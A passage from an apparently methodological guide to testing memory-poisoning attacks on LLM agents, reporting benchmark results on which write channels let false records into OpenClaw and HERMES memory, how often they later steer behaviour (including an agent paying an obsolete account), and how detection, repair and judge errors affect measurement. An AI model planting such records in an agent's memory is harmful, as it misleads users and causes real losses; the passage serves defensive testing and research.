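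However, the differences between the frameworks are too small to rank them. Attack success ranged over only 4.2 points, while AutoGen's results had a standard deviation of 6.9 points across three runs. The published percentages for clean accuracy are consistent with 36 questions per run, which would make the gap between LangGraph and OpenClaw ten answers out of 108. The low clean scores are also a problem, because the accuracy of an agent that gets only a quarter to a third of clean questions right can't fall much further. A developer should therefore fix the clean control before injecting anything.

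### Storing, retrieving and using

As well as the final answer, the developer should check whether each false record reached the store, whether the search returned it, and whether the answer followed it, because final answers alone don't show where a defence is needed. The developer should inject false records through every route by which the agent can write to memory, because the routes differ greatly.

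MPBench, the benchmark that Dash and colleagues built to compare these routes, has 3,240 attack cases. Each case checks the store after one session and the agent's behaviour in a later one. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that got through both stages:

| Write channel and content | OpenClaw: stored | Affected later behaviour, if stored | Both | HERMES: stored | Affected later behaviour, if stored | Both |
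|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction to remember | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Explicit instruction that waits for the user to say "yes" | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Summary of history, with a repeated claim | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| Standing policy, with a plain false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
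| Standing policy, with an invented past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Finished task turned into a procedure | – | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |

OpenClaw has no equivalent of the last channel. It stored 34.3% of the planted content on average across the kinds of attack, while HERMES stored 66.7%. Stored content then affected later behaviour in 17.4% of cases on OpenClaw and 64.7% on HERMES. This is partly because HERMES loads its memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

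Testing storage alone would have given a misleading picture of OpenClaw's weak points. OpenClaw stored the instruction that waits for a "yes" almost four times as often as the immediate one, but the two affected later behaviour about equally often overall. The rates of later effects among stored cases can also be based on very few cases. If OpenClaw ran all 600 cases with plain false facts, it stored about 50 of them, and only about three of those affected later behaviour.

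When an agent stores so little, the developer can't learn much about the later stages from natural injections. The developer should therefore write the false records straight into the store in a separate run. This run measures retrieval and use for every fact, but not how easily an attacker could get the records in.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, followed malicious content further, to its practical consequences. In an example they give, a supplier's document contains a payment procedure that is valid only until June 30. The agent stores the payment details without the date, and on July 13 it sends money to an obsolete account. They ran 310 cases on each of 24 configurations, combining two agent programs (OpenClaw and HERMES), four memory systems and three models. On average, the attacks got this far:

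| Stage | Share of all cases |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote something to memory | 91.1% |
| The malicious content was in memory afterwards | 84.2% |
| The agent recalled it in a later task | 76.1% |
| The agent acted on it | 53.7% |
| The intended harm followed | 50.3% |

The largest drop, 22 points, came between recalling the content and acting on it. Once an agent had acted on the content, the harm nearly always followed. The researchers looked for that harm in the records of the simulated services rather than relying on the agent's account of its actions. If the purchasing assistant schedules payments, a developer testing it should likewise check the payment date it sets as well as the date it gives the user.

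### Finding out whether a record caused the answer

An agent can retrieve a false record and then give a wrong answer for some other reason. The direct way to test whether the record caused the error is to change it and have the agent answer again from the same point. Ahad and colleagues ran this kind of test after a failure by removing records one at a time, and Gao and colleagues confirmed the effect of planted records by deleting them. These tests take too long for an agent in everyday use because every retrieved record requires another run.

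Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, do the slow work in advance. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model rewrites one retrieved record, removing whatever looks harmful and keeping the rest. The agent then continues the task once with the original record and once with the rewritten one.
2. The researchers note whether the rewriting changed the next action, stopped an attack, prevented a policy violation or rescued a failed task. They repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result.
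3. They train a smaller model to predict these four outcomes from the task, its history and the retrieved records. In use, this model scores each record before the agent acts, and no replay is necessary.

DriftGuard is better than the alternatives but far from reliable. On MPBench, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the best alternative, Claude Opus 5 with a few examples in its prompt. A perfect detector would score 1 and a random one would score 0.04, because only 4.1% of the retrieved records misled the agent.

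At a threshold that flags 10% of harmless records, DriftGuard caught 55% of the harmful ones. Among 1,000 retrieved records, 41 of them harmful, it would flag about 23 harmful records and 96 harmless ones, so four out of five flags would be wrong.

False alarms do less harm here than in a system that deletes records, because DriftGuard only rewrites what it flags. In one defence test on another benchmark, attack success fell from 46.7% to 5.3% and the share of completed tasks rose from 47.7% to 77.3%. The defence added 1.52 seconds per task, and direct replay was about 20 times slower.

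Asking a model to remove suspicious content works better for harmful instructions than for plain false facts. A false value such as "60 days" in a record about Harlow doesn't look suspicious, so the model is given no basis for changing it. In a planned test, the developer knows which records are false and can correct them.

Pan and colleagues also note that changing one record at a time misses interactions between records. The developer should therefore correct all copies of a false claim at once, then restore the false copies one by one to see how many it takes to mislead the agent.

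### Deleting the false records

The last part of the test shows whether the agent can recover. In MemSecBench, Chen and colleagues started the repair test from a separate copy of the poisoned memory used for the attack. They gave the agent a general request that didn't identify the planted content, so it had to find the problem as well as fix it.

Among the successfully poisoned cases, the agent removed or neutralised the malicious content 86.3% of the time. It kept every legitimate memory it needed in 62.5% of cases, and did both in 56.1%. In about 30% of cases, it dealt with the poison but lost something the user wanted. A test that checks only for the poison would miss this loss, and an agent could pass it by deleting its whole memory.

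Repair success depended on the combination of memory system, model and agent. With A-MEM as the memory system and GPT-5.5 as the model, repair succeeded in 93.3% of poisoned cases on OpenClaw and 24.0% on HERMES. A good result for a memory system in one agent is therefore weak evidence that it will work well in another.

The researchers inspected the store after the repair instead of accepting the agent's word that it had deleted something. They didn't repeat the later task, however, so their results don't show whether the agent's behaviour recovered. For the purchasing assistant, the developer could try three repairs on separate copies:

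1. Ask the agent to check its memory for mistakes.
2. Tell it that Harlow's 60-day terms are wrong.
3. Delete the known false records by hand.

After each repair, the developer should inspect the store and ask all the original questions again. If accuracy stays low after the manual deletion, the store may still hold copies of the false record that the agent made, or the true record may be missing. Adding the true record back helps to show which. If that restores the right answer, the record was probably missing or hard to find, but if the agent still says "60 days", it is probably reading a copy. Testing again several rounds later would show whether the falsehood comes back, since an agent can infer it again from its logs.

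### How many runs count as independent

The results of asking one poisoned agent 50 questions are not independent, because the agent answers them all from the same memory store and after the same decisions about what to save. If it happened to drop a false claim while summarising, it is more likely to answer every question about that claim correctly.

The 150-round experiments by Chen and colleagues show how much this can matter. In one analysis, they ran five models on each of nine topics, and every topic had its own planted falsehood. On four topics, all five models ended with contaminated stores, and on the other five topics, all five ended with clean ones. Running a second model on a topic therefore added little information. Statisticians express this loss as a design effect:

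$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{N}{D}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs, $m$ is the number of runs that share a topic, and $\rho$ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With $m = 5$ and $\rho = 0.69$, $D$ is about 3.75, so the 45 runs provided as much information as 12 independent runs.

Applied to 60 runs, the same similarity gives:

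| Design | Design effect | Independent runs it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 60 topics, one model each | 1 | 60 |
| 12 topics, five models each | 3.75 | 16 |
| 6 topics, ten models each | 7.2 | 8 |

If half of the 60 runs fail, a developer who treats them as independent would calculate a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. With 16 effective runs, the margin is about 25 points, so the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

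The same formula applies to questions within a run, but with a different $\rho$, which the developer has to estimate. If it is only 0.1, fifty questions in one run count as about 8.5 independent questions, and no number of questions could count as more than 10. More runs with different facts would be a better use of the budget than more questions about the same facts.

A small pilot may not reveal the problem. In Chen and colleagues' results, differences between topics accounted for 2% of the variation with three topics, but 69% with nine. None of Gemma-3-27B's first three runs ended in capture, but 68% of its 44 later runs did. The researchers calculate that detecting a difference of 30 percentage points between two models' capture rates requires 44 topics per model, and detecting a difference of 20 points requires 98.

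Comparing a treated run with a control run on the same topic avoids much of this loss, because an unusually hard topic affects both. Chen and colleagues measured design effects of 1.14 to 1.47 for such comparisons, so 60 pairs would be worth between 41 and 53 independent ones. For the purchasing assistant, this means calculating the drop in accuracy for each supplier and then averaging over suppliers.

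### Errors by automated judges

Automated scoring also adds errors. Lazer and colleagues counted an answer as a match when its vector was similar enough to the expected statement's vector. "Harlow allows 30 days" and "Harlow allows 60 days" differ only in the number, so a method like this could count a correct answer as a match for the false claim.

The persistent-memory experiment shows signs of such a problem. It had a "false poison rate" of 17.6% to 25.0%, which the study doesn't explain further. If this is the share of clean questions whose answers matched a planted claim, some of the 45% to 49% attack success may also come from chance matches.

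A language model can judge meaning more flexibly, but it makes mistakes too. MemSecBench's judge agreed with one human annotator on 90.6% of 500 labels and with another on 91.8%. Let $\alpha$ be the share of harmless answers that a judge wrongly marks as poisoned, and $\beta$ the share of poisoned answers that it misses. If the true rate of poisoned answers is $p$, the measured rate is

$$p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha.$$

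Suppose both error rates are 9%. A true failure rate of 50% would still be measured as 50%, but a true rate of 5% would be measured as 13%, and an agent that never failed would appear to fail 9% of the time. Judging errors therefore matter most when failures are rare, as they should be in a well-defended agent. A true difference of 20 points between two runs would also shrink to about 16. An overall agreement rate isn't enough to correct for these errors because it doesn't separate $\alpha$ from $\beta$.

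The choice of judge can also favour some agents over others. MemSecBench used DeepSeek-V4-Pro both as its judge and as one of the three models under test, so the judge may have scored answers in its own writing style differently. Dash and colleagues checked a random sample of the MPBench judge's decisions by hand but did not report an agreement rate. Most of the violations that Ahad and colleagues counted depended on a single judging model.

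The simplest remedy is to ask questions with short, exact answers, so that a program can compare "30" with "60" without a judge. Where answers need interpretation, the judge's input shouldn't identify the run they came from, and people should label a random sample from every run. They should check both answers the judge passed and answers it failed, to estimate how often it wrongly passes or fails an answer.
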